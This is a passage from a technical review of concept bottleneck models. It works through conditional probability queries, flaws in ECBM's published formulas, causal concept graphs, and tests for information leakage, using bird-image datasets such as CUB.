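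The class probability is a conditional query, p(A | x, breast), and its exact value is 0.766. Xu and colleagues' appendix has a separate formula for this query, which gives 0.726. For each possible belly, the formula takes class A's share of the two classes' combined probability, which is 0.953 with a yellow belly and 0.5 without one. It then weights the two shares equally, although a yellow belly has a probability of 0.59. The normalising sum covers only the classes, but it should also cover the unknown concepts.

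The error is small here, but with 111 unknown concepts, the formula would give absurd combinations as much weight as plausible ones. The paper's own correction formula avoids this problem, since adding up its probabilities over the unknown concepts gives the right answer.

### Questions about the whole dataset

Xu and colleagues derive the probability of a full set of concepts c, given a class y, in four steps:

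1. By Bayes' rule, p(c | y) = p(y | c) p(c) / p(y).
2. The overall probability of a set of concepts is an average over photographs, p(c) = Σₓ p(c | x) p(x). If every photograph counts equally, p(x) is 1 divided by the number of photographs.
3. Within each photograph, the concepts are treated as independent, so p(c | x) = ∏ₖ p(cₖ | x).
4. The energies supply the remaining probabilities. The global energy gives p(y | c) = e^(−E_global(c, y)) / Σₘ e^(−E_global(c, yₘ)), the concept energy gives each p(cₖ | x), and the class energy gives p(y) = Σₓ p(y | x) p(x).

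Together, these steps give

p(c | y) = p(y | c) Σₓ p(x) ∏ₖ p(cₖ | x) / Σₓ p(y | x) p(x).

The program finds p(cₖ | y) by summing the joint probability of all the concepts given y over every combination of the other concepts. To find p(cₖ | y, cⱼ), it divides the probability of concepts k and j occurring together in class y by the probability of concept j in that class. For p(cₖ | cⱼ), it averages both probabilities over the classes before dividing.

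Suppose the dataset has just two photographs. "Yellow breast" and "yellow belly" each have a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Class A has an overall probability of 0.5, and the global energies are those in the earlier table.

| Breast | Belly | Probability of this set | Probability of A, given this set | Probability of this set, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.41 | 0.953 | 0.78 |
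| yes | no | 0.09 | 0.500 | 0.09 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 0.500 | 0.09 |
| no | no | 0.41 | 0.047 | 0.04 |

The 0.41 in the top row is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. Multiplying it by 0.953 and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.78. The three answers are then:

- p(belly | A) = 0.78 + 0.09 = 0.87
- p(belly | A, breast) = 0.78 / 0.87 = 0.90
- p(belly | breast) = 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82

Without any information about the breast or class, the probability of a yellow belly is 0.50. Breast and belly color are therefore strongly linked in the calculation, even though it treats them as independent within each photograph. The link comes from the difference between the photographs, one of which shows a mostly yellow bird.

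### Checking the formulas

With 112 concepts, computing p(cₖ | y) requires summing over about 2.6 × 10³³ combinations for each photograph, and every extra concept doubles that number. A program can instead estimate p(cₖ | y) by drawing sets of concepts from each photograph's probabilities and weighting each set by p(y | c). The estimate is the share of the total weight that belongs to sets containing concept k.

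The query p(cₖ | cⱼ) doesn't need the large sum at all. It covers every class, and for any set of concepts the class probabilities p(y | c) add up to 1, so they drop out. What remains is

p(cₖ | cⱼ) = Σₓ p(cₖ | x) p(cⱼ | x) / Σₓ p(cⱼ | x).

In the example, this is (0.81 + 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.82 again. The global energy is the only part of ECBM that links concepts, but it has no effect on this answer about how concepts are linked, so a standard CBM's concept probabilities would be enough to compute it. This is hard to see from Xu and colleagues' printed formula, which has an extra factor of p(y) that gives common classes too much weight. The extra factor matters little on CUB, since the species have similar numbers of photographs.

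The printed formulas also have two problems with normalisation. In the formula for p(c | y), the sum that should normalise p(y | c) adds up the energies instead of their exponentials. For a bird with a yellow breast and belly, the two global energies are 0 and 3, so the class probabilities would be 0.33 and 0.02, which don't add up to 1. Negative energies could also produce negative probabilities. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the definition of p(y | c) in the appendix includes the exponential.

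The other problem is that the printed formula uses e^(−E_concept) without dividing by each photograph's normalising sum. This matters because training doesn't make the sum the same for every photograph. The concept loss depends only on the difference between a concept's "present" and "absent" energies, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the loss. If both energies of all 112 concepts were 0.1 higher for one photograph than for another, the first photograph would get about 1/73,000 of the second's weight. Dividing by the missing sum restores equal weights. The program that Xu and colleagues ran may have handled both problems correctly.

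Even with these repairs, the dataset formulas and the correction formula describe different distributions. This is easy to see if the dataset contains only the photograph from the energy table. The two formulas should then agree, but they don't:

| Query | Correction formula | Dataset formula |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly, given a yellow breast | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Yellow belly, given a yellow breast and class A | 0.73 | 0.41 |

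In the correction formula, the global energy makes sets of concepts that fit together more probable. The dataset formula uses the same energy only to divide each set's probability between the classes, so sets that fit together get no advantage. It also uses the energy at full strength, while Xu and colleagues multiply it by 0.01 in the correction formula when they search. With the 0.01 weight, the correction formula would give 0.27 instead of 0.73 in the table's bottom row.

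A user therefore can't rely on a dataset-level answer to predict what ECBM will do after a correction. A consistent method would calculate p(c, y | x) from the joint energy for every photograph and average the results. That would require either computing the enormous normalising sum that ECBM was designed to avoid or finding a good way to sample from the joint energy.

### What the experiments found

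Xu and colleagues tested the queries on CUB, mostly with one species, the Black and White Warbler. For pairs drawn from 20 concepts, they compared ECBM's probabilities with those calculated from the labels. Errors could range from 0 to 1.

| Query | Average error |
|---|---|
| Both concepts, given the species | 0.0033 |
| One concept, given the other and the species | 0.0096 |
| One concept, given the other, across all species | 0.0017 |

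These errors are very small, but the two queries about the warbler are easy. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that all images of a species in CUB have identical concept labels, so the true value of p(cₖ | y) is always 0 or 1. The low errors suggest that ECBM has learned the warbler's labels, but they can't show whether it would give 0.7 for a marking that 70% of the birds have.

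Once the species is known, a second concept adds no information either. If every Kentucky Warbler has the same label for its crown, learning that one of them has a black bill doesn't change the answer. If no bird of the species has a black bill, the query is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. So this test can't measure whether ECBM has learned how concepts vary together within a species.

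The query across all species is more informative because its true values can be fractions, such as the share of birds with yellow breasts that also have yellow bellies. But the global energy drops out of the formula for this query, so a low error is evidence of good concept predictions rather than of well-learned links.

Xu and colleagues say they used a "hard version" of the formulas that yields 0/1 results, but they don't describe it further. If the true values and the answers were all 0 or 1, an average over the 400 pairs would be a multiple of 0.0025, which 0.0033 isn't. The program may instead have rounded the predictions for each photograph and then averaged them. That would leave one set of concepts per photograph and reduce the huge sum to something close to a count.

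The paper is also unclear about which concepts the figures cover. The appendix lists the 20 as nine bill shapes and eleven wing colours, but the main text discusses belly and under-tail colours when it describes the same results. The appendix also says that most of the warbler's joint probabilities are close to 1, which is impossible for a list containing nine bill shapes, since a bird has only one. The list probably doesn't match the chart.

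The paper charts the results of the same queries for a CBM and a CEM but doesn't report their errors, so it isn't clear how much better ECBM did. The charts do show that one can compute answers from these models too, although the paper describes this as something existing CBMs can't do.

### When a common concept is not an important one

Xu and colleagues also report p(cₖ | y), which they call the "importance" of a concept, for the top three concepts of four species. The values look close to those from the labels. The top concepts include a black eye and a black bill for the Black and White Warbler, and a yellow breast and a yellow belly for the Kentucky Warbler.

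But a concept can be common in a species without helping to identify that species. Suppose every Kentucky Warbler has black eyes and a yellow belly, while 90% of other birds have black eyes and 10% have yellow bellies. Both concepts have a probability of 1 given the species, but seeing black eyes multiplies the odds of a Kentucky Warbler by only 1.1, while seeing a yellow belly multiplies them by 10.

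Park measures a concept's importance for a particular decision instead. In the latent class model (LC-CBM), the label predictor is linear, so each concept's contribution to the score of species y is

w(y, j) × (p(cⱼ | x) − average p(cⱼ)),

where w(y, j) is the label predictor's weight and the average covers the training images. For a photograph of a Rose-breasted Grosbeak, which the model identified with a probability of 83%, the largest contributions came from the fact that the belly and breast did not have a solid pattern. For a Bank Swallow, nearly all of the evidence was of this negative kind, such as the lack of a perching bird's shape. A list of the concepts most often present in each species would miss it.

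### Three readings of one answer

Suppose a program gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.85 for Kentucky Warblers. People could take this number in three ways.

- **As a regularity in the data.** It would mean that 85% of the warbler photographs have the label "yellow belly". In CUB the share must be 0% or 100%, so this reading would be wrong. Even a correct figure would describe the labels, which can differ from the birds.
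- **As a regularity in the model's predictions.** It would mean that the model gives warblers a yellow belly with an average probability of 0.85, perhaps because branches hide some of the bellies.
- **As a causal claim.** It would say what would happen if someone changed the bird, or changed a value inside the model. Nothing in the calculation supports this.

ECBM's dataset formulas average the model's predictions over the chosen photographs. Comparing these averages with the labels can reveal a gap between the model and the data. If a probability is 100% in the labels but 85% in the model's predictions, a user can look at the photographs that lower the average.

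Xu and colleagues' formula for p(cₖ | y, cⱼ) gives the model's probability that a concept is present, but they sometimes describe it as the probability that the model "correctly predicts" the concept. These can be very different. If a species never has red wings and the model gives "red wing" a probability of 0.05, the formula gives 0.05, but the model is right with a probability of 0.95.

### Getting answers from other models

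A hard CBM already provides every term in ECBM's dataset formula. Its concept predictor gives each p(cₖ | x), and its label predictor gives p(y | c). A program can average over photographs and apply Bayes' rule in the same way. The formula is exact for a hard CBM because the model treats concepts as independent within each photograph. The model's answers to conditional questions also agree with its corrections.

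An even simpler method is to count. Among the warbler photographs in which the CBM predicts a black bill, the program finds the share in which the CBM also predicts a black crown. This treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. As with ECBM's formula, the answer depends on which photographs are in the collection.

The independence assumption matters most when the photographs are ambiguous. If all the photographs were like the blurred one in the earlier example, a hard CBM would give a yellow belly a probability of 0.45 whether or not the breast was yellow, while a joint model could give 0.95 for birds with yellow breasts. With clear photographs, the hard CBM would capture most of the link between breast and belly color through the differences between birds.

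The normalised joint models include links within photographs, but they differ in how easily a user can query them.

| Model | One concept given another | Concept given a class | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | An average over photographs | Sampling or counting | Misses links within ambiguous photographs |
| ECBM, published formulas | The same average | Sampling or counting | The answers disagree with ECBM's own corrections |
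| Global SCBM | A chart of correlations, or sampling for probabilities | Sampling | The chart shows correlations between logits |
| LC-CBM | Exact for each photograph, then an average | Sampling | The answer depends on the latent classes it learned |
| Probabilistic circuit | Exact | Exact | The answer describes the training labels |

Vandenhirtz and colleagues display their global SCBM's links as a correlation matrix for all 112 CUB concepts. The matrix gives a quick overview, but its entries aren't conditional probabilities. In the earlier SCBM example, two logits had a correlation of 0.8, yet confirming one concept raised the probability of the other only from 0.30 to about 0.39 under exact conditioning. The matrix also describes only the links that remain after the model has processed the photograph. Two concepts that the network recognises perfectly could occur together in every bird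 and still have no correlation in the matrix.

For LC-CBM, the probability that two concepts are both present in a photograph is

p(cₖ, cⱼ | x) = Σ_z π_z(x) p(cₖ | z, x) p(cⱼ | z, x),

with one term for each latent class z. Averaging this over the photographs and dividing by the average probability of concept j gives p(cₖ | cⱼ) without sampling. Queries about a species still need samples, because the label predictor uses all the concepts at once.

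Users can also look at the latent classes. One contains phoebes, pewees, flycatchers, a kingbird and the Bank Swallow, all small, plain, brownish-grey birds. Park suggests that such groups show which species are hardest to tell apart, where one distinguishing concept would be most informative. This helps users find good questions, but the same class can give different concept probabilities for different photographs, so its profile isn't a set of frequencies.

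Probabilistic circuits are the most convenient for class queries, which they answer exactly. Chen and colleagues' model can also find the combination of attribute values that contributed most to a prediction. Another type of explanation shows whether a wrong prediction would have been right if the image network had given some attribute values different probabilities.

However, since the circuit doesn't use images, its answer about how often stop signs are red wouldn't change if the image network began to miss red signs. To find that kind of fault, a user would also have to query the image network's predictions.

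### Observing a concept and setting it

None of these conditional queries gives the effect of changing a concept. In Park's example, people who wear earrings are more likely to wear a necklace, because both are common among people who have dressed up. But putting earrings on someone wouldn't make them more likely to be wearing a necklace.

In this example with invented numbers, half of the people in a set of photographs have dressed up. Of these, 90% wear earrings and 80% wear a necklace, and they choose each independently. Among the others, 10% wear earrings and 20% wear a necklace.

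If we observe earrings, the person has probably dressed up, and the probability of a necklace is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74.

If we instead put earrings on a randomly chosen person, the earrings are not evidence of whether that person has dressed up. The probability of a necklace is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, as it was before. Causal researchers write this as p(necklace | do(earrings)), where "do" means that someone sets the value from outside.

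*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) builds circuits that can compute both answers. Each circuit follows a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Here, arrows run from "dressed up" to "earrings" and from "dressed up" to "necklace". The circuit multiplies the probability of being dressed up or not by the probabilities of earrings and of a necklace in that case. To set the earrings, the program replaces the earrings probabilities with 1, so that being dressed up no longer affects the earrings. The top line of the calculation then becomes 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.50.

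Once the program has built the circuit, each such query takes time proportional to the circuit's size, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method also needs a causal graph, either supplied by a person or estimated by an algorithm. It assumes that no unlisted variable affects two of the listed ones, which would be false if "dressed up" were missing from the list.

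Adding a photograph makes the problem harder, because an exact answer would require a model of how the picture depends on the attributes when someone changes one of them. Chen and Zhao avoid this by multiplying two sets of attribute probabilities, one from the image network and one from the circuit, with an adjustable weight to balance them. On ordinary test images from five datasets, their model was about as accurate as five others, with a small lead on most datasets. Its lead was much larger on altered images, such as those with unfamiliar transformations or misleading associations, where the image network's predictions were less reliable.

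Chen and Zhao's method treats a user's correction as setting a value, which can waste information. Confirming the earrings in a photograph should raise the probability of a necklace to 0.74, but the causal calculation leaves it at 0.50. They reduce this loss by correcting the attributes nearest the top of the graph first. Correcting "dressed up" changes the probabilities of both earrings and a necklace, whichever calculation the program uses.

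### Causal concept graphs

In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) make the classifier itself follow a causal graph to reduce "causal opacity", the difficulty of understanding the hidden causal structure behind a network's decisions. The model begins with possible arrows among all the concepts and the class, then removes arrows until no loops remain. It predicts each variable from the ones that point to it, so a user can follow the prediction step by step.

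When the user sets a concept, the program ignores the arrows leading into it and recalculates only the variables that depend on it. In the earrings graph, setting "earrings" to present doesn't change "dressed up" or "necklace", but setting "dressed up" changes the other two. A user can also block the influence of one variable on another and see whether the prediction changes. This would help check, for example, whether a hiring model's decision depends on a concept it should ignore.

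Dominici and colleagues report that their models generalised as well as ordinary networks, which have no visible causal structure. Correcting wrong intermediate steps improved the final predictions and the reliability of the explanations for individual cases.

The graph shows how the model reaches its prediction, but it may not describe the world correctly. De Felice and colleagues call a model causally transparent if a user can understand its internal causal structure, and causally reliable if that structure matches reality.

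If "dressed up" isn't on the concept list, a model with an arrow from earrings to necklaces could fit the photographs perfectly, with a 74% chance of a necklace for people with earrings and 26% for those without. Setting "earrings" to present in this model would raise the probability of a necklace from 50% to 74%. A model with the arrow reversed would fit the photographs equally well, but the same change would leave the probability at 50%. Choosing between them takes evidence from outside the photographs, such as an experiment or knowledge of how people dress.

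## Testing whether the prediction really runs through the concepts

A list of concepts explains a class prediction only if the model used those concepts to make it. In a CBM, the label predictor receives only the output of the concept layer, but that output can carry information beyond the concepts, so the design doesn't guarantee that the prediction relies on them.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of Kentucky Warblers and Yellow Warblers, which both have yellow breasts. A soft CBM gives "yellow breast" a score of 0.97 for every Kentucky Warbler and 0.91 for every Yellow Warbler. A user would correctly read both scores as meaning the breast is yellow, but the label predictor can tell the species apart perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.94. If the user confirms the yellow breast, the program gives both species the same score, and class accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

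### Leakage and direct paths

Mutual information puts a number on this. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H is entropy. Write Ĉᵢ for the model's score for concept i, Cᵢ for its true value and Y for the class. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates two kinds of leakage:

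- **Leakage about the class:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score tells more about the class than the true concept does.
- **Leakage between concepts:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score tells more about another concept than the true concept does.

In the example, the true value of "yellow breast" gives no information about which of the two species a bird belongs to, while the score gives one bit. If only the Kentucky Warbler has a black crown, the score also gives one bit about the crown, so both kinds occur together.

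The formula for leakage between concepts can also flag reasoning that a user would want. Suppose a branch hides every belly, and the model gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.95 when the breast is yellow and 0.12 when it isn't. The probability then shows with certainty whether the breast is yellow, which a true belly label would not. The formula counts this as leakage, although it is sensible to infer a hidden part's colour from a visible one. Replacing the probability with a 0 or 1 drawn from it removes the extra information about the breast if the model has the link between the two concepts right.

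*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* uses a single measure for all the concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage is the information about the class that the concept scores add once the true concepts are known. To estimate it, researchers can train two classifiers, one to predict the class from the true concepts alone and the other to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average loss on held-out examples minus the second's. In tests on artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally fell when the real leakage fell. They were steadiest with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Some estimates were negative, though true leakage cannot be, so small estimates are weak evidence of leakage.

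The measure cannot detect leakage on CUB when all 112 concepts are used. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a linear classifier given the true values of these concepts identifies every species correctly. H(y | c) is therefore zero, and so is the measured leakage of any model, however much information its scores carry. This is one reason researchers remove concepts from CUB before testing for leakage.

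A direct path gives the label predictor class information that bypasses the concept predictions. The predictor becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of image features with no concept labels. ECBM's class energy has this role. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such paths as a source of leakage, but separating the two helps with testing because a direct path is visible in the model's design and can often be switched off, while leakage is hidden in values that look like ordinary concept predictions.

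### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they showed that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying only on features of that concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that soft scores let a label predictor use information about other concepts or the class. They found that this leakage also occurs with hard concepts, though it is weaker. A pattern of zeros and ones can still carry extra information, for example if the concept predictor gets a few unimportant concepts wrong in a way that identifies the class.

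In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) give an example with a photograph of a Green Violetear, a hummingbird. They masked the parts of the bird that showed certain concepts. The logits of several of those concepts went up instead of down, and two of the four concept predictions shown in the paper became wrong, but the CBM still named the species correctly. Leakage would explain this, although the concepts that remained correct might also have been enough to identify the bird.

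Huang and colleagues also propose a score for how neatly a network's internal units group by concept. On CUB, CEM scored 0.36 and an ordinary CBM 0.50, even though CEM's concept and class predictions were slightly more accurate. The figures come from a single training run and, as the paper acknowledges, don't show that the units respond to the right part of the picture.

### Training on shuffled labels

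Park tested for leakage by making the concept labels meaningless:

1. Redistribute the concept labels at random, so that each training image gets the complete list of some other image.
2. Retrain the model with the same settings.
3. Measure class accuracy on the ordinary test images.

Shuffling preserves how common each concept is and which concepts occur together, but the labels are no longer related to the picture or its class. A model that predicts the class from what the concepts mean should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. The hard CBM and the LC-CBM scored 1%. The SCBM scored 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across three runs. The label-free CBM scored 65%, about the same as with the correct labels.

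So the label-free model hardly needed meaningful concepts. Its final layer reads continuous activations that a linear layer computes from a frozen network, and several hundred of them can retain most of the network's information about the image, whatever they were trained to represent. The method normally discards concepts that its units fail to match, but Park had to turn this check off because it would have removed every concept.

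Park ran the test because linking the concepts might have opened a new route for leakage. The LC-CBM's result is good evidence that it didn't. The test didn't include a soft CBM trained on images and classes together, the model one would most expect to fail.

### Replacing the model's concepts with true ones

The shuffled-label test requires retraining, but a simpler test works on a trained model. It measures class accuracy first with the model's predicted concept scores, then with every concept set to its true value. If the label predictor uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should rise with the true values. If it relies on other information in the predicted scores, replacing them removes that information and accuracy falls.

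In Park's experiments, correcting concepts to their true values raised the accuracy of the hard CBM, the SCBM and the LC-CBM but sharply lowered that of the label-free model. On CIFAR-10, after only 50 corrections in random order, the label-free model had already fallen from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the LC-CBM had risen from 87.7% to 89.9%.

A fall can have other causes, though. To set a label-free concept to "present", Park replaces its activation with the average over training images that have the concept. A full set of these averages may not resemble the activations for any real image, so the label predictor might handle it badly even without leakage.

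### Withholding concepts

With fewer concepts to learn from, a model that predicts only from concepts should get worse. If its accuracy barely changes, the class information is probably coming from somewhere else. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* gives class accuracies, in percent, for full and shortened concept lists:

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AWA2, 85 concepts | AWA2, 9 concepts |
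|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Hard CBM | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| SCBM | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| CEM | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |

The first row shows the accuracy a linear label predictor can reach from the concepts alone. On AWA2 with nine concepts, CEM beats it by nearly 16 points, so much of CEM's accuracy must come from image information in its concept vectors. The hard CBM and the SCBM lose more than 20 points on both datasets, as they should. On CUB, CEM's accuracy stays below the first row, so its small loss there suggests leakage but doesn't prove it.

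### Corrupting concepts on purpose

Another test is to give the label predictor incorrect concept values and see whether the predicted class changes. If it stays the same when every value is incorrect, the prediction can't depend much on the concepts.

I found no published test of exactly this kind for these models, but

Park's experiment with wrong answers comes close to testing this. The hard CBM became much less accurate when the program treated those answers as correct, so its predictions do depend on its concepts.

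When a model stays accurate despite wrong concept values, the result is harder to interpret. The LC-CBM tolerated many wrong values by checking each one against the others, which doesn't require any information to bypass the concepts. A clean test would replace all the concept values with the true values for another species, so that the false values are consistent with one another.

### What the tests can tell us about ECBM

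Xu and colleagues trained CEM and a "hard ECBM" on CUB, withholding different shares of the concept groups, and plotted class accuracy. The hard ECBM's accuracy improved gradually as it received more groups, and they concluded that it suffers less from leakage than CEM.

That conclusion doesn't apply to the standard ECBM. Its class energy takes no concepts as input and reached 82.5% on CUB by itself, so withholding concepts should make little difference to the complete model. A hard ECBM that depends on the number of concepts has probably lost the direct path or uses it much less. The paper doesn't define the hard variant, so the experiment doesn't show how much the standard model's predictions depend on its concepts.

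Park also did not include ECBM in the leakage tests. With shuffled concept labels, its class accuracy would probably stay far above chance, because the class energy is trained on only the image and the class. Learning meaningless concepts might damage the shared image network, but it wouldn't remove the direct path from image to class.

Corrupting the concepts would probably have little effect either. Suppose the class energy favours the correct warbler over a gull by 3, and a false list of concepts makes the global energy favour the gull by 100. Xu and colleagues weight the global energy by 0.01 in their searches, so those 100 points count as 1 and the warbler still wins by 2.

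Almudévar and colleagues did measure ECBM, using attributes that they had left off the concept list. One classifier predicts a hidden attribute N from the true concepts C, and another also receives the model's internal representation Z. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about N that the representation removes:

[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N).

Two of the datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, contain artificial scenes in which the class is an object's shape. The listed concepts are poor evidence for the shape. The hidden attributes are the horizontal axis in MPI3D and the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D. All figures are percentages.

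| Model | MPI3D: hidden information | MPI3D: class accuracy | Shapes3D: hidden information | Shapes3D: class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 45.5 | 100.0 |
| CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 100.0 | 15.8 | 100.0 |
| ECBM | 25.2 | 99.9 | 47.1 | 100.0 |
| SCBM | 24.3 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 29.7 |

Every concept model in the table predicted its concepts with 100% accuracy, but the SCBM, whose label predictor receives only zeros and ones, identified the shape less than a third of the time. The CBM, CEM and ECBM were almost always right, so they must have obtained the shape from the image in some other way.

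The SCBM's internal representation holds about as much hidden information as the CBM's, but its label predictor can't use it. Measuring what a representation contains therefore doesn't show what the prediction depends on.

Almudévar and colleagues conclude that CEM and ECBM generally keep the most hidden information, but for ECBM this is clear only on Shapes3D. ECBM kept slightly less than the CBM on MPI3D, CIFAR-10 and AWA2, and its lead on CUB is within the reported variation. The measure also can't distinguish leakage from the direct path in ECBM, because the class and concept energies share the same image features.

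### Birds on misleading backgrounds

Koh and colleagues made the TravelingBirds images by pasting birds onto new scenes. These images test whether a model relies on the background, which is one kind of information that might affect the predicted class without passing through the concepts.

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, class accuracy on TravelingBirds was 58.4% for ECBM, 51.8% for the joint CBM and 37.3% for the standard network. The three were within three points of one another on ordinary CUB photographs. ECBM also predicted 94.5% of individual TravelingBirds concepts correctly, against 93.1% for the joint CBM. But it got all the concepts right for only 41.6% of the birds, compared with 71.3% on ordinary CUB.

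This result is encouraging for a model with a direct path, because that path could in principle use the background as an ordinary network does. Learning the concepts may have made the shared image features depend more on the bird, and ECBM's newer image network may also have helped. Running ECBM's class energy alone on the same images, with the same network, would separate these two explanations.

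### Is leakage always harmful?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary CBMs have no bottleneck, since a unit can encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss. The MPI3D and Shapes3D results support this argument, since class predictions still depended on information outside the concepts even when concept accuracy was perfect.

They argue that leakage also undermines corrections. The user's answer determines what value a unit should take if the unit encodes only its concept. If it also encodes other information, no single value is right, and the usual percentile rule is a workaround.

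Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on CEM, accepts that leakage can be harmful but argues that it is not always. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model that predicts from the concepts alone loses some accuracy, and users may then refuse to use it.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defines "benign leakage" by splitting each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Two conditions must hold approximately:

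- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together contain the class information that the concept list lacks.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. The part that a correction changes contains what concept i adds about the class.

To encourage this, training adds a penalty for predicting the wrong class after the program has set every concept to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the simplest solution for the network is then to read each concept from where the program writes it, instead of encoding it again elsewhere. One experiment supports this hypothesis. In an ordinary network trained with this penalty and no concept loss, the program wrote concept values into 22 chosen units. When the program wasn't writing to them, those units had learned to predict the matching concepts, with an average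 81% chance of ranking an image with the concept above one without it.

The main example is a CBM with 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled units. With the penalty, it reached 73.3% class accuracy on the shortened CUB list, against 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and predicted the concepts about as well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as for two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting values. Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched.

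That comparison shows the concepts still matter, but not that they account for the prediction. A weight's effect depends on how widely its input varies, and 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The model's 22 concepts are also no better than those of the CBM it beats, so better concepts cannot explain its 26-point gain in accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if the concept list is incomplete. This seems to me to confuse explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. A hard CBM with an incomplete list may be unable to explain why the bird is a Kentucky Warbler, but its concepts do explain why the model predicted one, even when the prediction is wrong. Benign leakage is acceptable to someone who wants accurate predictions that respond to corrections, but not for checking whether a model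 used a forbidden cue, because the leaked information could include that cue.

### Limiting the information or adding a residual

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy, and they worked in Park's shuffled-label test. They reduce accuracy only slightly when the concept list is nearly complete, but much more when it isn't, as on CUB, where accuracy fell from 69.6% to 47.9%.

Almudévar and colleagues instead keep continuous scores but limit the information they can carry. Their minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that unit j carries about the image beyond its concept. The penalty pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and training adds random noise to the unit. In the warbler example, scores of 0.97 and 0.91 correspond to logits of about 3.5 and 2.3. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise hides much of any remaining difference.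 A correction then sets the unit to 3 or −3, the values it was trained towards.

With a strong penalty, the hidden information fell to zero on both artificial datasets, and class accuracy fell to 24.9% and 30.1%, about the same as the SCBM's. A weak penalty left only 2.5% of the hidden information on Shapes3D, yet class accuracy stayed at 100%. The units had lost the floor and wall colours but evidently still encoded the shape, so a low score on this measure doesn't rule out leakage of class information.

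Hidden information was harder to remove with real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty reduced it only from 18.5% in the CBM to 17.6%. On CUB, it fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, while class accuracy dropped from 77.6% to 73.5%. Corrections worked best with weak and medium penalties on CIFAR-10 and CUB, and about equally well in all models on AWA2.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. As future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a variable for class information that the concepts lack, while keeping the concept units free of that information. This is close to what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage.

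*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, builds such a model. It adds 20 unlabelled residual variables to an SCBM and models their logits and the concepts' logits with one joint Gaussian distribution. Correcting a concept therefore also changes the residuals correlated with it. Training includes the penalty for wrong class predictions after all concepts are corrected.

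On the shortened concept lists, the residual SCBM reached 68.2% accuracy on CUB and 91.8% on AWA2, compared with 49.0% and 68.4% for the ordinary SCBM. Correcting all 22 concepts on CUB raised the residual SCBM's accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given the true concepts gets 84.9%, so the residual SCBM combines the corrections with information from the residuals. The residuals are binary, like the concepts, but 20 of them have about a million combinations, more than enough to identify each of the 200 species.

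In a stress test with 500 residuals and no penalty, correcting more and more concepts left class accuracy almost unchanged. Adding the penalty made the model respond to corrections about as well as it did with 20 residuals. Concept accuracy looked similar with and without the penalty, so a user who checked only the concepts could not have told that the class prediction barely depended on them when the penalty was absent.

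The joint Gaussian's contribution is less clear, because the experiments compare models with and without the penalty but not with and without the links between concepts and residuals. The paper also warns that those links may be weak within a single image, in which case a correction would barely change the residuals.
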